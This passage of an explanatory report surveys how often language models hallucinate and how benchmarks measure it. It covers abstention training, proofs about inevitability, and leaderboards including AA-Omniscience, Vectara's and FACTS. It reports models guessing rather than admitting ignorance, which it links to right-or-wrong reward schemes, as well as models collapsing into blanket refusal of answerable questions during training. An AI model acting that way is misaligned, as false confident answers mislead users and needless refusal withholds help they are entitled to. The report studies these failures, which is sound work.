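| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues add to it by proposing that each question state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses, and that developers build these penalties into popular benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions could still lead graders to score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

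To show how this affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.05, 0.28 |
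| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The models abstained more as the penalty stated in the question rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

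Lower accuracy does not always mean that a model has less knowledge. In the same study, two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, got 16.0% and 20.6% of the questions right, but GPT-5-mini abstained far more often. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

These experiments show that accuracy scores can count against a safeguard, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason. For example, OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini. The evidence is more direct when right-or-wrong scoring is used as the training reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that this reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to high hallucination rates.

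### Which other causes have experimental support

Surveys list many more causes, and Lamba and colleagues stress that several can combine in one error. The causes are then hard to separate. In their example, GPT-3 was given incomplete clinical prompts and wrote fluent but invented prescriptions. These could have come from gaps in the data, from training or from the way the model generated its answer.

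There is good experimental evidence that faulty training data can lead models to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data, including a 2025 study of medical models by Alber and colleagues. It hardly takes an experiment to show that outdated data can also cause errors, since a model whose data ends in September 2023 can't have learned from it who won medals at the 2024 Olympics.

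There is also experimental evidence from Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models on information that was new to the models. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination rates first fell and then rose as training continued. This is stronger evidence than a list of bad answers because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

Decoding is the step in which software picks each token, and the case for it as a cause of falsehoods is more mixed. Random picks explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but always picking the most likely date would probably have produced the same wrong birthday three times. Randomness matters more when the model can also produce the right answer, as with the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions.

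Models also misread the text they are given. Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happened in the systems they tested on BBC articles, but they did not identify which part of the model or its training was responsible.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but they start from different assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns calibrated models. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the claim for every language model that a computer can run. Imamura (2026) notes in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that a simple version of such a result follows from mathematics of the 1930s.

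A system that must answer yes or no to every question of the form "Will this program ever stop?" will get at least one wrong. Someone can write a program that asks the system whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and if it answers no, the program stops.

This argument assumes that the system is computable, that the questions are rich enough to include such cases, and that the system must always give a definite answer. It makes no assumptions about neural networks or training data. It also counts a single wrong answer as failure, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot will err on ordinary questions, such as someone's birthday, that don't involve uncomputable problems.

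Kalai and colleagues reply that a system need not always answer. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to anything it can't handle. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. Their own theorem implies that it must be badly calibrated as a model of language, but users have no reason to mind. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

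The reply is sound, but a program that refuses nearly everything is not much use. Imamura therefore asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. He considers a formal theory of arithmetic that can prove some statements, refute others, and do neither for the rest. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest.

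A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer as soon as it found one. It would never be wrong, but on some statements it would run forever. A time limit would fix that, but the program would then abstain on some statements it could eventually have settled. Arithmetic with addition alone doesn't have this problem, because an algorithm can settle every statement in it.

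The proofs and the reply are therefore compatible. A system can avoid all false answers by abstaining, but in some domains it must then leave answerable questions unanswered. For everyday facts, the number of such questions has to be measured.

### Has training models to abstain worked?

A common method gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested one such method, TruthRL, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

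After training, the models answered 56% of the questions on average, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The results varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 16% of those answers wrong. On PopQA, it answered only 20% of the questions, but 29% of those answers were wrong.

The trained models also abstained on some questions that the original models had answered correctly. On average, the original models had answered about 84% of these abstained questions wrong and roughly one in six right.

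The team also tried training each model only to answer correctly, leaving abstention to a separate program that withheld low-confidence answers. One version of this program reads the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. When it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The difference is small, but the separate program is more practical because an operator can change the confidence threshold at any time. Retraining with different TruthRL rewards changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

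Some models are far more sensitive than others to a reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen-3-4B with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", which cut its wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. It abstained on 41% of the questions and answered about 49% correctly. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the base model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

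Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can end in blanket refusal. Let $v$ be a number that controls the model's tendency to answer, and $\sigma(v)$ the resulting probability of answering, between 0 and 1. In their simplest case, training changes $v$ at the rate

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

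where $m$ is the average score from answering. The second term pulls the model back toward its original tendency, $v_0$, with strength $\beta$. If the training set contains many hard questions, answering everything loses points on average, so training lowers the tendency to answer. Easy questions suffer too, because the model's decisions on easy and hard questions share parameters. As $\sigma(v)$ approaches zero, so does the factor $\sigma'(v)$, which multiplies both the reward signal and the pull back. The model then has almost nothing to draw it out of silence. Meanwhile its average score rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress.

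In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, measured on 500 questions that the model could usually answer. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten steps, but began answering again after more than 6,000.

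*KARL* also reports irreversible collapse with fixed rewards of this kind, but TruthRL shows that this doesn't always happen. Che and colleagues deliberately built a training set on which answering every question loses points, and they suggest that TruthRL's data may not have met this condition.

Their remedy resembles the separate confidence check. The model answers every question during training and also learns to estimate its chance of being right, and the operator sets a threshold only when the model goes into use. With this method, the smaller model went from answering 47% of the questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence estimates from the model's internal activity, so the method has not been tested with confidence that a chatbot states in words.

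## How often are models wrong from memory, and has the rate fallen?

In its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions without giving them documents or search tools. The model with the best net score answered about 31% of the questions wrongly in November 2025 and about 5% a year later. But some new models were wrong more often than their predecessors, and the model with the highest accuracy still answers more than a fifth of the questions wrongly.

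### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Each question has one short answer, and OpenAI kept only questions that its model GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o, then the company's main model, answered 38% correctly. Kalai and colleagues later tested Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 71% correctly.

OpenAI also has an internal test, PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, the company reported results for its models o3 and o4-mini, and for the older o1, in the newer models' system card (a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks).

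| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 was more capable than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct ones and more false ones. The numbers fit this. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. o4-mini is a smaller model and knows less, but it too usually answered.

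Outsiders cannot rerun PersonQA, but AA-Omniscience later showed the same pattern. In the results Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026, o1 answered 45% of all questions wrongly, o3 54% and o4-mini 60%.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. They wanted questions that matter at work, unlike the trivia in some older tests.

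A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a case the Privy Council decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer concerns the documentation rather than Python.

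The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The team checked their difficulty on models from many developers and used the results to make the final set hard enough. The rates therefore don't show how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions, most of which are easier. Outdated training data explains few of the errors, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025.

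Each model is instructed to reply with only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know rather than guess. A judge model then grades the reply against the answer key. The team chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the first judge because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did.

The judge's instructions treat some hedged replies as abstentions. For example, if a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy and replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. The rules for precision are less consistent. "100.2 million" counts as correct if the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct if the key is "28". Such cases are probably few, but they make score differences of about a point hard to interpret.

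Using GPT-5 to write and filter the questions could also favour or disadvantage OpenAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

### The first results, November 2025

Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, answering 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% correctly but about 49% incorrectly.

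Most models made little use of the option to abstain, although all had received the same advice not to guess. One attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%.

Larger models generally knew more, but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates (measured here over the questions a model did not get right). General ability was also a poor predictor of net score. Llama 3.1 405B, which scores well below the leaders on most tests, had a better net score than the newer and more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to Llama's hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

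No model led in every field:

| Field | Best net score in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Further down the ranking, a model's overall rank can differ greatly from its rank in a single field. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis colours the results for each field on a scale from the worst model in that field to the best, so readers can compare models on law, for example, but cannot tell whether models err more often on law than on health.

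### A year of leaderboards

Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard as new models appear. The table shows which model led on five dates. The last row is based on a revised set of questions.

| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8, Claude 4.1 Opus | 39%, Grok 4 | 26%, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| 4 March 2026 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56%, Gemini 3 Pro | 25%, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
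| 24 April 2026 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57%, GPT-5.5 | 17%, Grok 4.20 |
| 16 September 2026 | 44, GPT-6 Astra | 67%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1%, MiniCPM5-1B |
| 1 November 2026 | 54, Gemini 4 Carbon | 68%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 4%, Gemini 4 Argon |

On each date, three different models held the three records, so the model that answered the most questions correctly was never the one that guessed least often when it lacked the answer.

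The hallucination rate needs the most careful reading. The March leaderboard also gave two older Claude models a rate of 0%, but these look like missing values, since one of the two, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a rate of 48% at launch. The 1% that Jackson and colleagues listed in September for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, seems genuine but is not very impressive. Llama 3.2 1B, another small model, answered only 7% of the questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B can answer about as few, it must have declined to answer nearly all of them.

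The records are also unrepresentative of most models. Of roughly 250 models and settings on the March leaderboard, more than half had hallucination rates of 80% or higher, and only about two dozen were below 50%. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a hallucination rate of 99% and an accuracy of 8%, so it gave wrong answers to about nine in ten questions.

### The revision of October 2026

By autumn 2026, the leading models were answering two thirds of the questions correctly, and some questions no longer separated one model from another. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that no longer separated models, along with 600 that it had published in 2025, which developers could since have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

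Most models scored slightly lower on the new version. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. They fell because the questions had become harder, not because the models had become worse. Artificial Analysis warns in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out its methods, that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis also changed the judge, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. This may have shifted the results slightly. For example, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 39% at launch to 41% in March, even though the model and, nominally, the questions were the same.

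None of these changes could explain a rise in the best net score from 4.8 to 54. The revision lowered most scores, and the largest gains since September came from a new model. When Artificial Analysis announced version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon joined the leaderboard within days and scored 54. With 3,000 questions, the sampling error on these scores is about two or three points either way, so Carbon's lead is probably real. The two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and third-placed Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance.

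Voss reported in the press that Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, another Gemini 4 model. The 4.2% may therefore be Argon's rate.

### More knowledge or more abstention

A model can give fewer false answers because it knows more, or because it abstains more often when it doesn't know. The net score combines these two effects, but accuracy and the share of all questions answered wrongly help to separate them. The table gives both measures for five pairs of results that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026.

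| Comparison | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 91% to 50% | 40% to 22% |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 29% to 27% | 90% to 34% | 64% to 25% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex | 41% to 52% | 82% to 87% | 49% to 42% |
| o1 to o3 | 35% to 38% | 69% to 87% | 45% to 54% |
| GPT-5.2, medium to highest effort | 38% to 44% | 61% to 80% | 38% to 45% |

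Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more of these questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but its share of wrong answers fell by almost half because it guessed less often. The change was more extreme in the Chinese model GLM-5, which answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GLM-4.7 but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

GPT-5.3 Codex improved in the other way. Its share of correct answers was 11 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, and its share of wrong answers was 7 points lower. But on questions it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed even more often than GPT-5, so its hallucination rate was higher even though it gave fewer wrong answers.

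o3 really was worse than o1 in this respect. It gained 3 points in accuracy but answered 9 points more of the questions wrongly. Most of the additional wrong answers replaced abstentions or partial answers.

The last row compares GPT-5.2 at two settings. With the most reasoning, it answered more questions correctly but also many more wrongly. Longer reasoning may turn up a plausible answer that the model would not otherwise have offered. More reasoning did not increase wrong answers in every model. GPT-5 was wrong on 62% of the questions at minimal effort and on 47% to 49% at low, medium and high effort. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made fewer errors on legal questions with more reasoning, though their test requires the model to cite sources.

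Progress was also uneven across OpenAI's successive models. On the March leaderboard, the share of wrong answers was 49% for GPT-5, 32% for GPT-5.1, 45% for GPT-5.2 and 42% for GPT-5.3 Codex, each at high or highest effort. GPT-5.1 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but abstained far more often, and GPT-5.2 largely reversed that increase in abstention.

GPT-5.5 also combined high accuracy with frequent guessing. In April, Jackson and colleagues listed it with the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so GPT-5.5 answered 37% of questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy but led by 13 points on net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

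OpenAI's next large model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better, with a net score of 44 on AA-Omniscience in September. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, so it can't have been much above 65%, which means the model answered at most about 22% of the questions wrongly. OpenAI's announcement also reported a large improvement on its internal hallucination benchmark, but AA-Omniscience is better evidence because OpenAI did not define it.

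### Two leading models in November 2026

Two of the current leaders differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so by the same arithmetic it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to about 5% of the questions. The calculated figures are approximate because the leaderboard rounds its numbers.

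| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 is the clearest current example of a model with high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly than any other model on the leaderboard, but on those it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but usually declines to answer the rest.

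The net score favours Carbon because it takes off a full point for each error. If it took off half a point, the two would be almost level, at about 57 for Fable and 56 for Carbon, and a smaller penalty would increase Fable's lead. A researcher who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, which supplies more correct answers, but someone who can't check would be much safer with Carbon.

Gemini 4 Argon goes further in the same direction. Its hallucination rate of 4% means it can't have answered much more than 4% of all questions wrongly. But its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, though, it is a strong model overall. In late October, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above it on the Intelligence Index, a general score that Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests.

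Carbon's gain therefore comes from both greater knowledge and more abstention. Its accuracy was about 4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, on a harder set of questions, and its share of wrong answers was about 5%, compared with 22% for Gemini. Abstention accounts for most of that difference. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the improvement came mostly from greater knowledge. Accuracy rose from 36% to 68%, while the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 69%. The share of wrong answers still fell, from about 31% to 22%, because there were far fewer questions left to get wrong.

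A newer model's general score can't replace these figures. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model, released in November, the highest score on the Intelligence Index, at 65. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of that index, with 10% for accuracy and only 5% for a low hallucination rate, so a model could rank first and still guess at every question it can't answer correctly.

### Errors on easy questions

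Hard questions show what a model does when its knowledge runs out. Users may be more surprised when a model fails at something easy, or gets it right once and wrong the next time. On 24 November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a test that Google DeepMind built for these failures.

The exam has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

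Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models both leniently and strictly. The lenient score measures whether a model succeeds on a family at least once in four attempts. The strict score measures whether it succeeds consistently, over repeated attempts and over the related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

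The gap between the two scores was much wider for weaker models, up to 80 percentage points. These models could usually solve the tasks but often failed to do so. Small error rates add up quickly when every attempt must succeed. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time.

The team wrote the exam's original prompts to make models fail, and kept a prompt only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. The resulting error rates are presumably higher than a random sample of easy questions would produce.

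The exam also tests memory much less than AA-Omniscience does. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those tasks than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs contradicts the picture it was given, so neither knowing more facts nor abstaining when its memory fails would prevent the error.

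## How far do supplied documents and web search reduce errors?

A document or a web search can supply facts that a model's training data left out, but the model may still misread the text or add claims that aren't in it. When Fan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 search the web, its average hallucination rate fell from 60% to 30%. When the prompt already includes a document, the measured rate depends heavily on the document and the grader. GPT-4o's published hallucination rates for summarising articles range from 1.5% to 40%.

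### Vectara's leaderboard of summaries

Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-based AI systems, has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. Each model must summarise the same articles, using only the facts in each one. A classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of a model's summaries that score below 0.5.

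The original test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Some models refused to summarise some of them, apparently because certain words triggered content filters, so the company scored the models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarised.

By August 2025, this test was close to saturation. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 1.9% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, a difference of about four summaries across 831 documents.

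### Harder articles, higher rates

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One of these, from an electronic device's reference manual, explains how pin voltages determine the order in which the device tries to start up. Stricter instructions now forbid the model to infer anything and limit the summary to a fifth of the article's length.

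| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

Most rates rose, but by very different amounts, so the ranking changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had a slightly higher rate than gpt-oss-120b on the old articles but the lowest rate of all on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, led many other tests but did not make the top 25. The higher rates don't show that models had become worse, since both the articles and the instructions had changed. In the new test, Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of complex articles than of simple ones, and generally more for longer articles.

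The new rate covers only the articles that a model summarised, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, which is the share of articles summarised, and leaves models that answered fewer than 95% out of its top 25 list.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells HHEM and the Hallucination Corrector, and it recommends both at the end of the post that introduced the new test. One of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard in August 2025. This does not show that the rates are biased, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because the new articles are not public. Vectara's own staff contributed to the most useful criticism of the leaderboard so far.

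### How well the classifier works

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the open version of HHEM with human judgments in four collections of summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) The paper used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a classifier catches and the share of sound ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. HHEM scored 66% on average when it judged whole summaries, and GPT-4o scored 77% with the best instructions tried. The commercial version of HHEM may do better than the open one.

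On the original leaderboard, most of HHEM's mistakes were probably hallucinations it missed. It flagged fewer than 1% of the best models' summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that.

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge to improve on HHEM. It gives a judge model the article, the summary being checked, and several other summaries of that article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. These annotations show which mistakes summaries of the article tend to contain and how people classified borderline cases.

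The team tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, all labelled by people. FaithBench's creators chose articles from the original leaderboard whose summaries automatic detectors often disagreed about, so the set is unusually difficult. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best of the other methods reached 69%. However, FaithJudge can't be used on a new document until people have annotated summaries of it.

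FaithJudge also ranks models more accurately than the original leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs that can be formed from the ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotators, while the original leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

FaithJudge's rates are much higher than the leaderboard's. The following results are for GPT-4o, which had a rate of 1.5% on the August 2025 leaderboard.

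| Task | Responses judged hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Summaries of difficult articles (FaithBench) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Summaries of other articles | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Answers to questions from supplied passages | 7 of 139 (5%) |
| Descriptions of businesses, written from a data record | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Most of the gap, but not all of it, comes from the choice of sources, because the team also left out those on which no earlier model had hallucinated. The 72 difficult articles belong to the original collection of 1,000, so even if GPT-4o had summarised all the others perfectly, its 29 flawed summaries would make a rate of 2.9%, about twice the rate measured with HHEM. FaithJudge is probably stricter in some cases, and it counts a failure to summarise as a hallucination. Still, the original leaderboard seems to have understated how often models added to or contradicted the articles.

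### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Vectara pointed out that several models that reason before they answer did badly on the new articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. But these models differ from the leaders in many other ways, so the list can't show that reasoning was the cause. Comparing a model with reasoning turned up and turned down is a better test, and the old leaderboard has a few such pairs:

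- GPT-5 hallucinated in 4.9% of its summaries with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high reasoning.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4.4% without extended reasoning and 4.5% with it.
- DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 3.9%, and DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, 14.3%.

Reasoning therefore helped in one case, made no difference in another and was associated with far more errors in the third. FaithJudge results don't show that reasoning generally increases errors either. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o.

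Reasoning models may do poorly on the new articles because they connect facts that the article leaves unconnected, which the new instructions forbid. That would fit the pattern, but nobody seems to have tested it on these articles. Reasoning models may also write more, which gives them more chances to make errors. Fan and colleagues did find that models with stronger reasoning gave longer, more detailed answers in their own test. But length doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's old result, because its summaries were shorter than DeepSeek-V3's, averaging 77 words against 88.

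### Documents, search and memory in Google's FACTS tests

A model can be good at recalling facts but bad at sticking to a document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) measured four abilities separately in 15 models, including these two and answering questions about images. Most of the team works at Google.

The document test, which Google introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation, based only on that text. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response, and one unsupported claim fails it. The judges also fail evasive answers. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" would fail because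 it doesn't answer the question, even though it contains nothing false.

The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps. For example, one asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, so the model has to identify the creator and compare the dates of his films. Every model uses the same search engine. The memory test has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the team kept only those that five openly available models all got wrong.

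The table shows the percentage of accurate responses for six of the models.

| Model | Supplied document | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 84 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 78 | 56 |
| o3 | 36 | 75 | 57 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62 | 73 | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58 | 68 | 16 |

The columns contain different questions, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the effect of search. They do show that a model can be better than another at one ability and worse at a different one. o3 recalled more than Claude 4.5 Opus but was much worse at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on memory and 20 points higher on search, but 5 points lower on documents. That drop is larger than the sampling error, and it fits the model's poor result on Vectara's new articles. Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first on the overall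 FACTS score, which averages all four tests and so doesn't show the drop.

On the search test, Claude 4.5 Opus abstained on 17% of the questions and was wrong on about 10%, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 4% and was wrong on about 12%. Claude therefore gave slightly fewer false answers despite its lower score.

The document scores depend on imperfect judges. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 68 of which people rated as ungrounded. The published figures imply that GPT-5 correctly identified 46 of the 68, but also marked 69 of the 252 grounded responses as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 33 and wrongly marked 42. The ungrounded share would therefore be 36% by GPT-5's judgments and 23% by Gemini's, compared with 21% in the human ratings. If the judges behave similarly on the full test, the scores understate how often models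 keep to their documents.

### With and without web search

Search helps most clearly on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues cite results of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Around 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so scores have little room left to improve.

HalluHard was designed as a test that search would not solve. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time.

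HalluHard requires the model to cite its sources, except in programming, and its judge fetches their full text, including PDFs. Older methods such as SAFE use only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so they can miss evidence in a table or a footnote. On more than 120 claims about research papers, HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. SAFE agreed with them 82% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

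Two models took the test both with and without search. The rates are per claim, except in programming, where they are per response.

| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: without search, with search | Claude Opus 4.5: without search, with search |
|---|---|---|
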